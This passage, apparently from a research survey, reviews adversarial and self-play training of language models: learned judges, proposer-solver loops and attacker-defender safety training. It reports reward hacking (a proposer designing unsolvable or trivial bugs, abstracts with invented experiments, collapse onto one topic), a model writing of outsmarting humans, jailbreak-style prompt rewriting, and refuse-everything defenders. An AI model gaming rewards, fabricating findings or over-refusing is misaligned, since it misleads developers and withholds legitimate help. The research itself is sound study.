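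### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

SPIN trains the model directly on the text of reference answers. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, published in October, show them only to the judge. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the generator writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The judge, a separate language model, sees the task and the answer but never the reasoning. The generator's reward is

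r = D(task, answer) if the format is valid, and 0 otherwise,

where D is the judge's probability that the answer comes from the reference set. The generator learns by GRPO with a KL penalty, and the judge learns by ordinary classification.

RAL deals with an overly strong judge by pausing its updates when a running average of its accuracy passes 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. Each pause lasts up to 20 or 50 steps.

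The researchers tested RAL on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. All three have ground-truth answers, which the researchers used only for evaluation. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and Countdown scores include partial credit for well-formed wrong answers.

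| Task and generator | Exact reward | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, largest judge | Imitation of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) | 0.5% |
| Countdown, 1.7B | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) | 44.9% |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) | 94.5% |

A judge the same size as the generator gave a useful reward in every case, but on two of the three tasks it fell well short of the exact reward. On Countdown, generators trained against the smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. Closing the gap took a 1.7B judge for multiplication, about three times the generator's size, and a 32B judge for Countdown, about 19 times the generator's size. Bou and colleagues also cite an earlier method, RARO, in which one model served as both generator and judge and did worse than with exact rewards.

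The largest judges' advantage over exact rewards is within the margin of error on the first two tasks. It is clear for molecular formulas, where the judge's graded score could separate two wrong answers that an exact reward would treat alike. Plain imitation did even better on that task. RAL also trained for longer than the exact-reward runs, and every figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which a developer without ground truth could not identify.

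The judge also had more help than the paper's title suggests. For multiplication, its prompt describes the reference answers as exact products. For Countdown, the prompt lists the rules of a valid solution and states whether the generator modified the file that tests its answer. Bou and colleagues saw little cheating through that file, but such cheating would have been easy for the judge to spot because no reference answer modified the file.

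When the generator became good at multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, as GAN theory predicts. The judge's scores still tracked the size of the generator's remaining errors, so they can be useful even when its accuracy is near chance.

The largest experiment had no ground truth. A 32B generator wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles, and a 235B judge evaluated them. To stabilise training, the researchers kept training the judge on the generator's past abstracts and computed the rewards using a moving average of the judge's recent parameters.

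Outside evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of wrong picks, and random guessing would give 50%. With five commercial language models as evaluators, the rate rose from at most 4% before training to about 35% after. Human evaluators with biomedical training picked wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 37% when the best commercial model wrote the abstracts. The 55% has a margin of error of 9 points, so the improvement with human evaluators is less certain.

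The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell when the generator found a feature that worked, then recovered as the judge learned to recognise it. The rate at which the generator fooled outside evaluators also dropped at times, but it recovered each time. The judge's accuracy on old abstracts stayed high throughout, which suggests that the generator was not just returning to earlier tricks, as it could if the strategies were non-transitive. A developer would still need outside evaluators to decide when to stop training.

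### Judges of reasoning steps and judges that write criteria

RAL uses the judge to train the generator. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the generator to train the judge, which is a process reward model: it scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The generator takes a correct step in a mathematics solution and tries to introduce an error that the judge won't detect.

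| Generator's step | Judge's verdict | Generator's reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

This game is not constant-sum. The penalty in the last two rows stops the generator from confusing the judge with correct steps. A program checks whether a step is wrong by comparing the step's numbers, names, wording and order of operations with a reference solution. This external check is crude and could mark a correct step as wrong because of unusual wording.

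Both players were eight-billion-parameter models trained with optimistic gradients, KL penalties and a bonus for varied output. Half of the judge's training examples were correct steps, and the rest came from current and past generators. The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted odd faces and later took a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

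Juneja and colleagues used the trained judge to guide four other models through five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best previous method of training such judges, though a simple average of their individual scores gives 2.3. The stabilisers made a larger difference in a test with one of the four models, where accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.2% without optimistic gradients and to 78.4% without either them or the variety bonus.

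The judge missed errors that the generator rarely produced. It accepted solutions that applied a theorem whose conditions weren't met, such as solutions that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate. KataGo was similarly weak against strategies that its training opponent rarely used.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) trains a judge that writes criteria. For each medical question, one base model writes several answers and several rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. It uses one set of add-on parameters to write answers and another to write rubrics, so the two writers are close to equal in ability. A separate fixed model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score.

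The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- how widely the rubric spreads the scores of the answers
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric prepared in advance
- how much an answer improves, by the reference rubric, after a revision guided by the new one

This training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult medical test from 23.8% to 36.6% of the available points. Training with fixed reference rubrics raised it to 27.8%. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 both in training and to score the rubric-based tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3.2 accepts.

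### Does a learning judge resist reward hacking better?

GAN theory gives a reason to expect less repetition from a generator when its judge also learns. A generator can keep repeating any output that a frozen judge scores well. A learning judge trains on the generated samples, so it lowers the score of an output that is repeated among them.

Bou and colleagues asked a generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while all the reference abstracts were biomedical. In one run the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model that did not learn. It saw a real abstract beside each generated one, and its prompt named the field. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic in ecotoxicology. With a learning judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but then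 recovered.

The two judges differed in more than whether they kept learning. The learning judge had trained on thousands of real abstracts, and it gave a graded score, while Haiku gave a yes or no. A fairer control would train a judge on the same abstracts and then freeze it.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind. Its system also trains one model to write both answers and rubrics, and a small fixed model applies the rubrics. The paper then tests the trained model's answers on twelve benchmarks.

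| Source of reward | Average on twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model giving a single score | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from the untrained model | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3% |
| Rubric writer trained alongside | 69.3% |

The fixed reward model was by far the best at ranking answers on a standard test (86.4%, compared with 46.0% for the co-trained writer's rubrics), yet training against it produced the worst answer writer. Li and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that a static judge cannot prevent. But training with their frozen rubric writer came within one point of training with the learning one, a smaller difference than the 1.4 points that changing how often the two roles alternated could make to the average. Most of the 9.6-point gap therefore comes from replacing a single score with written criteria, and continued learning adds little.

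In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from updating the reward model between two rounds of training. After correcting for length, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's 54.1% of the time, compared with 47.2% after three rounds with a fixed reward model. When the researchers trained a different language model for one round, the rate was 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the updated one. Both reward models were fixed during that last test, so the gain came from using a better judge rather than from updating it during training.

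On this evidence, a learning judge helps, but only by a few points where the comparison is close to fair. The collapse onto oysters shows how badly a frozen judge can fail, but not how much of that failure letting the judge keep learning would prevent.

### What keeps the judge honest

A judge trained only to separate answers can learn any criterion that splits them, including one unrelated to quality. Ding and colleagues tested this by removing the reference rubrics from the rubric writer's reward. The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter model on the difficult medical test, a second medical test and a test of following instructions.

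| Training | Difficult medical test | Second medical test | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Learned rubrics with references | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Learned rubrics without references | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without the references, the model kept most of its gain on the test closest to its training data but fell below its starting point on the other two, so the first column alone would not have shown the problem.

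Instead of using outside references, some methods assume that a model's newer answers are better than its older ones. Li and colleagues' best version trains the rubric writer to agree with that ranking, and Shi and colleagues use it to label answers. If the generator has started to exploit the judge, these labels teach the judge to approve of the exploit. Shi and colleagues therefore discard pairs in which the current reward model clearly prefers the older answer, restart each update from the original reward model, and stop when the new version wins less than 60% of comparisons with the previous one. They still warn that unlimited rounds could lead to over-optimisation.

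Reference answers constrain the judge more firmly, but they teach it to check whether an output resembles them rather than whether it is true. The grant-abstract generator received only a title. Real abstracts often describe preliminary findings, so the generator learned to invent some. One abstract that fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators described a mouse experiment, found nowhere in its input, in which a new nanomedicine worked better than the most advanced drug candidate.

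## A problem-setter trained against a solver

A generator that learns to resemble reference answers, as in SPIN, can at best match them. In a proposer-solver loop, one role writes new tasks and the other tries to solve them, so training needs no human-written problems. Both roles start from the same language model and learn from the solver's results.

The rules of Go define winning before a game starts, but a problem-setter makes up each task itself. It can therefore write a task that has no correct answer, or one whose answer the solver learns nothing from.

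### The loop in Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built the loop around short Python programs. A single model plays both roles under different prompts. Each task involves a program, its input and its output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. One round runs as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs.
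3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the Python check and used mathematics questions in ordinary language. Their proposer and solver are separate copies of one base model. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

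r = 1 − 2|a − ½| − repetition penalty, with a minimum of 0.

Each question's penalty is the share of the batch with similar wording. The system keeps questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match, and the solver earns a reward of 1 whenever it gives the label.

The two formulas favour different tasks. When one attempt in ten succeeds, the proposer receives 0.9 in Absolute Zero but only 0.2 in R-Zero, before any penalty. When half succeed, it receives 0.5 in Absolute Zero and 1 in R-Zero. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

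Absolute Zero raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2% to 50.4% on a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%, but it started from a general model instead of a coding model. Absolute Zero reached 46.8% from that same general model, whose developer's ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 46.7%. The method therefore matched ordinary post-training without human examples, but there is little sign that it did better.

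Three rounds of R-Zero training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%, while training on a human-labelled set gave 50.6%.

Python checks only the answers, so the reasoning can contain anything that does not lower the score. A Llama model trained with Absolute Zero once wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues saw several such worrying passages and called for oversight of these systems.

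### When agreement replaces truth

R-Zero rewards its solver for giving answers that match its other attempts, which is called a self-consistency reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of reward with one based on a program's real output. The solver made 16 attempts at each task, and the self-consistency reward for an answer given in k of them was k/16.

Suppose ten attempts give answer A, four give B and two give C, and that B is correct. GRPO turns the rewards into the following advantages.

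| Answer | Attempts | Reward for agreement | Advantage | Reward for truth | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.625 | +0.76 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | −1.07 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C | 2 | 0.125 | −1.68 | 0 | −0.58 |

Agreement is a useful signal only while the correct answer is also the most common one. Here, the agreement reward makes the wrong answer A more likely and the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 attempts give A, each earns the maximum reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward on this task no longer changes the model.

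In R-Zero, the proposer's reward makes this condition harder to meet because it is highest for questions on which only half the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%.

Training eventually made the models worse. The four-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1% after the third round and fell to 46.5% after the fourth, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. When one set of parameters served as both problem-setter and solver, the larger model also peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

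Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. In a separate check with Gemini, the small model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the larger one kept improving until only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces variety or amplifies existing biases.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026), a study of R-Zero from October, found that some of the questions had missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. Others repeated the same mathematical structure in forms that a diversity check could count as different. The paper's remedy, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions and checks whether the underlying task is new.

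### A gate on the training data

Pu and colleagues tested whether filtering tasks matters more than choosing the right reward. Their solver had to predict what a Python program would print. A data gate admitted a task to the training pool only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format entered the pool.

The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreement among its 16 attempts. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's pass rate, estimated from eight further attempts. That pass rate was measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

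The researchers ran seven combinations, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, and repeated them on a matching task in a small programming language with 15 operators, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
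| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

On Python, every run learned if it had the gate and collapsed if it didn't. The solvers rewarded for agreement fell into the trap described above. Within about 200 steps, their agreement reward was close to 1 and their real accuracy was close to 0.

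The solvers rewarded for the real output collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects or on Python's internal randomisation. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words can list them in a different order each time it runs. Reasoning can't predict that order, so the reward carried little information.

The twin task separates these two causes. Its programs cannot have ambiguous outputs, and solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy even without the gate. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so this failure does not depend on quirks of Python. The test had 150 items, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The falls to 38% and 18% are clear, but the gains with the gate are less certain.

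Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The twin task limits the second claim to settings where a task can lack a definite answer. The gate is also an external check. Although the solver rewarded for agreement never learned the real outputs, Python had already removed every program that failed to produce a stable output.

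R-Zero's filter has no such outside help, since it relies on the solver's own answers. It still improved results, though it did not prevent the later decline. Without the filter, the model's average on general reasoning benchmarks was 26.7% instead of 31.2%, barely above the 26.3% it had before training.

### A truthful proposer and a faster collapse

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts, training on Python collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to real outputs writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts more easily agree on an answer, whether or not it is correct.

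This explanation is incomplete, because the gate also leaves only clean tasks in the pool, yet the same two rewards produced 67% accuracy with the gate on. The twin task does not clearly support the paradox either, since the solver ended at 38% with the proposer that had access to the truth and at 18% with the other proposer. The result does show that a truthful signal for one role cannot replace a truthful signal for the other.

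### The warning at a 5% leak

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate that admitted a fixed share of the tasks that failed the check. They trained both the problem-setter and the solver with the rewards that don't depend on real outputs. When the gate let through 5% of failing tasks, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the Python test fell only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%.

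The damage became visible much later. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak but only 0.4% at a 40% leak. Even at a 40% leak, an average that included other kinds of test was 32.9%, slightly above its value before training, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

The gap therefore gives an early warning, but computing it requires the correct answers. A developer who uses agreement because no answers are available can measure the gap only on a sample checked by other means.

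In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% in the strict run. The same leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

### How a proposer could win without teaching

Accepting only well-defined tasks does not ensure that they are worth solving. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) analyses this problem for a model that plants and repairs bugs in real software.

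The proposer receives a code repository, introduces a bug, removes or weakens tests that would reveal it, and supplies a script for running the tests. The system checks that the tests pass before the change, that some fail afterwards, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The solver receives the removed tests as a specification and has to make all the tests pass. Before grading, the system restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them.

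The solver earns +1 for a full repair and −1 otherwise. The proposer earns

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts succeed
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share of attempts that succeed.

Very hard bugs seem to pay best, but with eight attempts they often go unsolved and earn the penalty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

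R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This value is −0.28 at p = 0.05, peaks at 0.37 at about p = 0.26, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.5. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

They then argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could hold the solver at that target permanently, and describe how it could get around successive restrictions:

1. It adds a test that passes at random with the target probability.
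2. If the developer bans randomness, it makes the result depend on a scrambled number computed from the solver's code. The same code always gives the same result, but different repairs pass at about the target rate.
3. If the developer protects the tests, it hides the random failure in the program and makes the whole code base too confusing for the solver to find it.

Running the program twice, as in Absolute Zero, would not catch the scrambled number. It would also let through half of all programs that print the result of a coin flip.

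The solver cannot improve its results against such a bug, so its best response is to leave the code alone, and learning stops. Wei and colleagues call proposing such bugs a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for the proposer whatever the solver does. They add in a footnote that the term is not strictly accurate, since the solver could deliberately do worse, although it has no incentive to.

A proposer with less freedom can still narrow training to one kind of difficulty. It could set multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves. It could also chain familiar problems together. A solver that succeeds at each of three independent problems 60% of the time solves all three only 22% of the time. Either way, the solve rate stays near the target while the solver learns little that is useful elsewhere. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision strategy and note that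 it applies to Absolute Zero too.

This is an important difference from Go. In a two-player zero-sum game, more complete self-play should bring both sides closer to perfect play, which is what the developer wants. Here the proposer's perfect play defeats the purpose of training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting self-play rather than pursuing it to its end. They propose three safeguards:

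- Base the tasks on large and varied real data, such as many code repositories.
- Keep the proposer close to its original instructions, while letting it learn to pass the checks and judge difficulty.
- Do not use self-play to improve natural language without continued exposure to human language.

The dominant strategy remains theoretical. Wei and colleagues did not observe it in their 150 training steps, and a proposer that doesn't understand its training setup might never discover it. They did observe a much simpler failure, in which the proposer made trivial one-line changes when the prompt merely asked for bugs. It produced more useful bugs when the prompt told it to remove substantial code or undo past improvements.

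Evidence from longer runs suggests that proposers drift towards useless tasks. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs can be checked by a program. They argue that existing self-play methods plateau because the proposer learns to write artificially complex problems that do not help the solver. Checking answers reliably is therefore not enough to keep the problems useful.

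Their remedy gives the same model a third role, the Guide, which scores each problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds of training, a seven-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts per problem. The comparison gives the small model an advantage, because its training was aimed at the target problems.

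### How much the contest adds

The proposer's reward often improves results less than the term "self-play" implies. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it, Absolute Zero's average fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8% to 45.4%. Wei and colleagues replaced their proposer's reward with one that depended only on passing the checks, and this made a negligible difference to the results. In R-Zero, training the proposer raised scores by 1.5 to 1.8 points on three models and by 4.9 on a fourth.

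One likely reason is that the solve-rate estimates are noisy. When the true solve rate is 50%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The proposer also receives only a single number, with no information about what made the task hard.

A solve rate also doesn't measure how much the solver would learn. A tedious multiplication and an instructive proof can both have a solve rate of 50%. Huang and colleagues justify their 50% target with a lower bound on the distance between the solver and an ideal solver, which is largest at that rate. The actual distance could be greater for a harder question. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer when training on its task would change the solver in a similar direction to training on a set of reference problems. This adds an external standard of usefulness but requires having those problems.

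Fresh tasks seem to matter more than the competitive reward. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training both the bug-writer and the solver raised scores on two software benchmarks by 10.4 and 7.8 points, and did better throughout than training with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Training only the solver, on bugs collected from earlier self-play, did worse than training both. The bug-writer improves along with the solver, so its tasks keep changing even when its reward doesn't depend on the solver's results.

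### Running out of new problems

A proposer can stop producing useful tasks even when it isn't exploiting its reward. In Pu and colleagues' strictest setting, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the training pool. Admitting more invalid programs did not help, because the model was proposing too few tasks of suitable difficulty.

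*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, November 2026), a position paper with small experiments, measures how varied a proposer's tasks are to begin with. The researchers generated 1,000 requests in each condition and computed a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct kinds of request. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. A human-seeded collection of 175 instructions scored 20.0, and using the whole collection to guide the proposer raised the proposer's score to 29.1.

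Outside examples can therefore widen the range of tasks considerably. But the experiment did not train a solver on those tasks, so it does not show how much the extra variety would improve a solver.

In a separate test of repeated self-training, Yu and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model's score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, then improved little or fell. They attribute the lack of further progress mainly to errors in the labels the model gave itself. So a plateau after a few rounds can have causes other than a lack of new problems.

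Researchers disagree about the main cause. Bailey and colleagues blame a proposer that exploits its reward, while Pu and colleagues emphasise the gate. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that progress stalls because training stops adding information that the solver can learn. These explanations are compatible, since a strict gate can prevent collapse and still leave the solver with nothing new to learn.

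Several methods bring in outside material for this reason. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which uses labelled examples, and SPICE, which draws questions and answers from documents. Wei and colleagues' repositories serve the same purpose, because a model that interacts only with Python can learn how the language behaves but not what existing software contains. Chen and colleagues' survey concludes that closed loops use up novelty, and that nobody has established how little outside information they need to keep going.

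### Tasks that no program can check

Skills learned in these loops can carry over to other subjects. Absolute Zero trained only on code, yet it raised the coding model's mathematics average by 15.2 points. R-Zero trained only on mathematics and raised its four-billion-parameter model's general reasoning average from 26.3% to 31.2%. But these benchmarks all have answer keys, so the results don't show that the loop can train a model on tasks without correct answers.

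Search is an intermediate case because the loop can run without curated questions but still draws on information from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that earlier proposer-solver methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools. Its proposer writes questions for a solver that can use search, and the resulting agents match or exceed strong systems trained on human-written questions.

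For essays or scientific hypotheses, a judge model usually takes the place of a program. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right answer only 36% of the time without written criteria and 75% of the time with them. The best judge reached 84%. These examples were chosen to be difficult, so judges should make fewer errors on ordinary text, but training would reward a model for finding cases like these.

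Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue because those tasks have no unambiguous standard of correctness. Pu and colleagues' gate has no direct equivalent for these tasks either. When a deterministic program prints the same output twice, that output is the correct answer by definition. But a judge can give an essay the same wrong score twice, so a gate based on consistent scores would admit tasks that the judge reliably scores wrong.

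## An attacker trained against a defender

In safety training, one model, the attacker, earns its reward by writing prompts that draw harmful answers from another model, the defender. The defender has to answer safely and still help with harmless requests. Developers already write such attacks by hand, which they call red-teaming, and train their models on the ones that worked. But a model can learn to recognise a fixed collection of attacks without becoming safer against new ones, so several groups now train the attacker and defender together.

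No program can decide in general whether an answer is harmful, so a judge model usually supplies the reward. The defender can also easily be safe by refusing everything, so a reward for safety alone would produce a useless model.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, a method first posted in 2025 in which one model plays both roles. A round runs as follows:

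1. The system draws a seed prompt. Half the seeds are harmful requests, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites the seed to mislead the defender while keeping its intent. Half the seeds skip this step.
3. The same model, as defender, sees only the resulting prompt and answers it. Each role reasons privately first.
4. WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter classifier, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

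The defender's reward has one term for safety and another for refusing only when it should. The attacker receives the opposite of both. If each term is worth one point, the defender scores as follows:

| Prompt | Answer | Safety | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
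| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, and one that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2. This works only if the harmless prompts stay harmless, so the attacker earns a further reward for preserving the seed's intent. Both roles also earn a reward for using the required format.

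Liu and colleagues justify the approach with a theorem about a simpler game. In this game, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe answer, and exactly 0 for a refusal. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. According to the theorem, a defender at Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would give the defender a payoff of −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

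The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. If the defender's answers vary at random, the proof covers only their average reward. For example, if a good answer to some prompt earns 0.5, a defender could answer that prompt unsafely a third of the time and still average zero. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

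Self-RedTeam made models considerably safer, but they still often gave harmful answers. On WildJailbreak, a test set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. The model still complied with 97.9% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 99.2% before training. A method that adapts its attack over several turns of conversation still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

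Training against a learning attacker (self-play) led to fewer harmful answers than training on fixed attacks. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 37.2% after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. Both runs mixed in examples of ordinary conversation. Without those examples, the rate after self-play was 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

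The attacker also benefited from an opponent that kept changing, because its tactics became more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

### Always refusing can be an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* (May 2026) that the theorem allows a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe answer earns more than 0. The defender cannot do better than refusing, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0. Neither gains by changing its strategy, so always refusing is part of an equilibrium.

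An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others well, can also be part of an equilibrium. Its payoff against this attacker is still 0, because the attacker never sends a prompt that would reveal the difference. Reaching an equilibrium therefore does not ensure the model is useful.

The objection is correct for the game in the theorem, but Self-RedTeam uses a different reward. A quarter of the defender's prompts are harmless seeds that the attacker does not modify, and the defender loses points for refusing them. A defender that refused everything could score higher by answering these prompts, so always refusing is not an equilibrium of the game with this reward, as long as the judge labels those prompts correctly.

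Harmless prompts reduce over-refusal but don't eliminate it. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, a Llama model complied with only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Wen and colleagues trained a defender without an attacker, using plain harmful prompts. Its compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 99.2% to 49.6%, but it complied with 99.6% of the harmless requests in another test, so a single test can miss over-refusal.

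### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

The second objection from La Malfa and colleagues concerns training both roles in the same weights, θ. Let r be the defender's reward, y_A the attack and y_D the answer. The defender's objective is J_D = E[r] and the attacker's is J_A = −E[r]. The paper gives the sum of their gradients as

E[r · (∇log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇log π(y_A))],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The first term improves the defence and the second improves the attacks. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two collide in the shared weights, leaving a mediocre attacker that puts little pressure on the defender.

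This expression does not follow from those definitions. The weights affect both the attack and the answer, so the full gradient of the defender's objective is

∇J_D = E[r · (∇log π(y_D | y_A) + ∇log π(y_A))].

The attacker's full gradient is exactly the negative of this. The two cancel, and a model trained on their sum would never change.

The published expression is correct only if each role's gradient runs through that role's own outputs. The defender's part is then g_D = E[r · ∇log π(y_D | y_A)] and the attacker's is g_A = −E[r · ∇log π(y_A)]. Self-RedTeam trains this way, because each role's reward adjusts only the text that role wrote. It also rescales each role's rewards separately. The expression is therefore a fair approximation of the real algorithm, even though its derivation is faulty.

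With these gradients, a small defender update of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

η (g_A · g_D − ‖g_D‖²).

The first term comes from sharing weights, and the second is the ordinary loss from facing a better defender. Learning to defend makes the model worse at attacking if g_A · g_D is negative, as the objection supposes, and better if it is positive. The mathematics does not determine the sign, and the paper's experiments compare trained models without measuring the sign. Each role has its own instructions, so a large network may be able to keep the two roles mostly separate.

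La Malfa and colleagues also note that a failed attack becomes less likely after the update, and interpret this as the model avoiding prompts it can already handle. But an attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop attacks that fail, so this effect is not evidence against sharing weights.

### Separate adapters on one model

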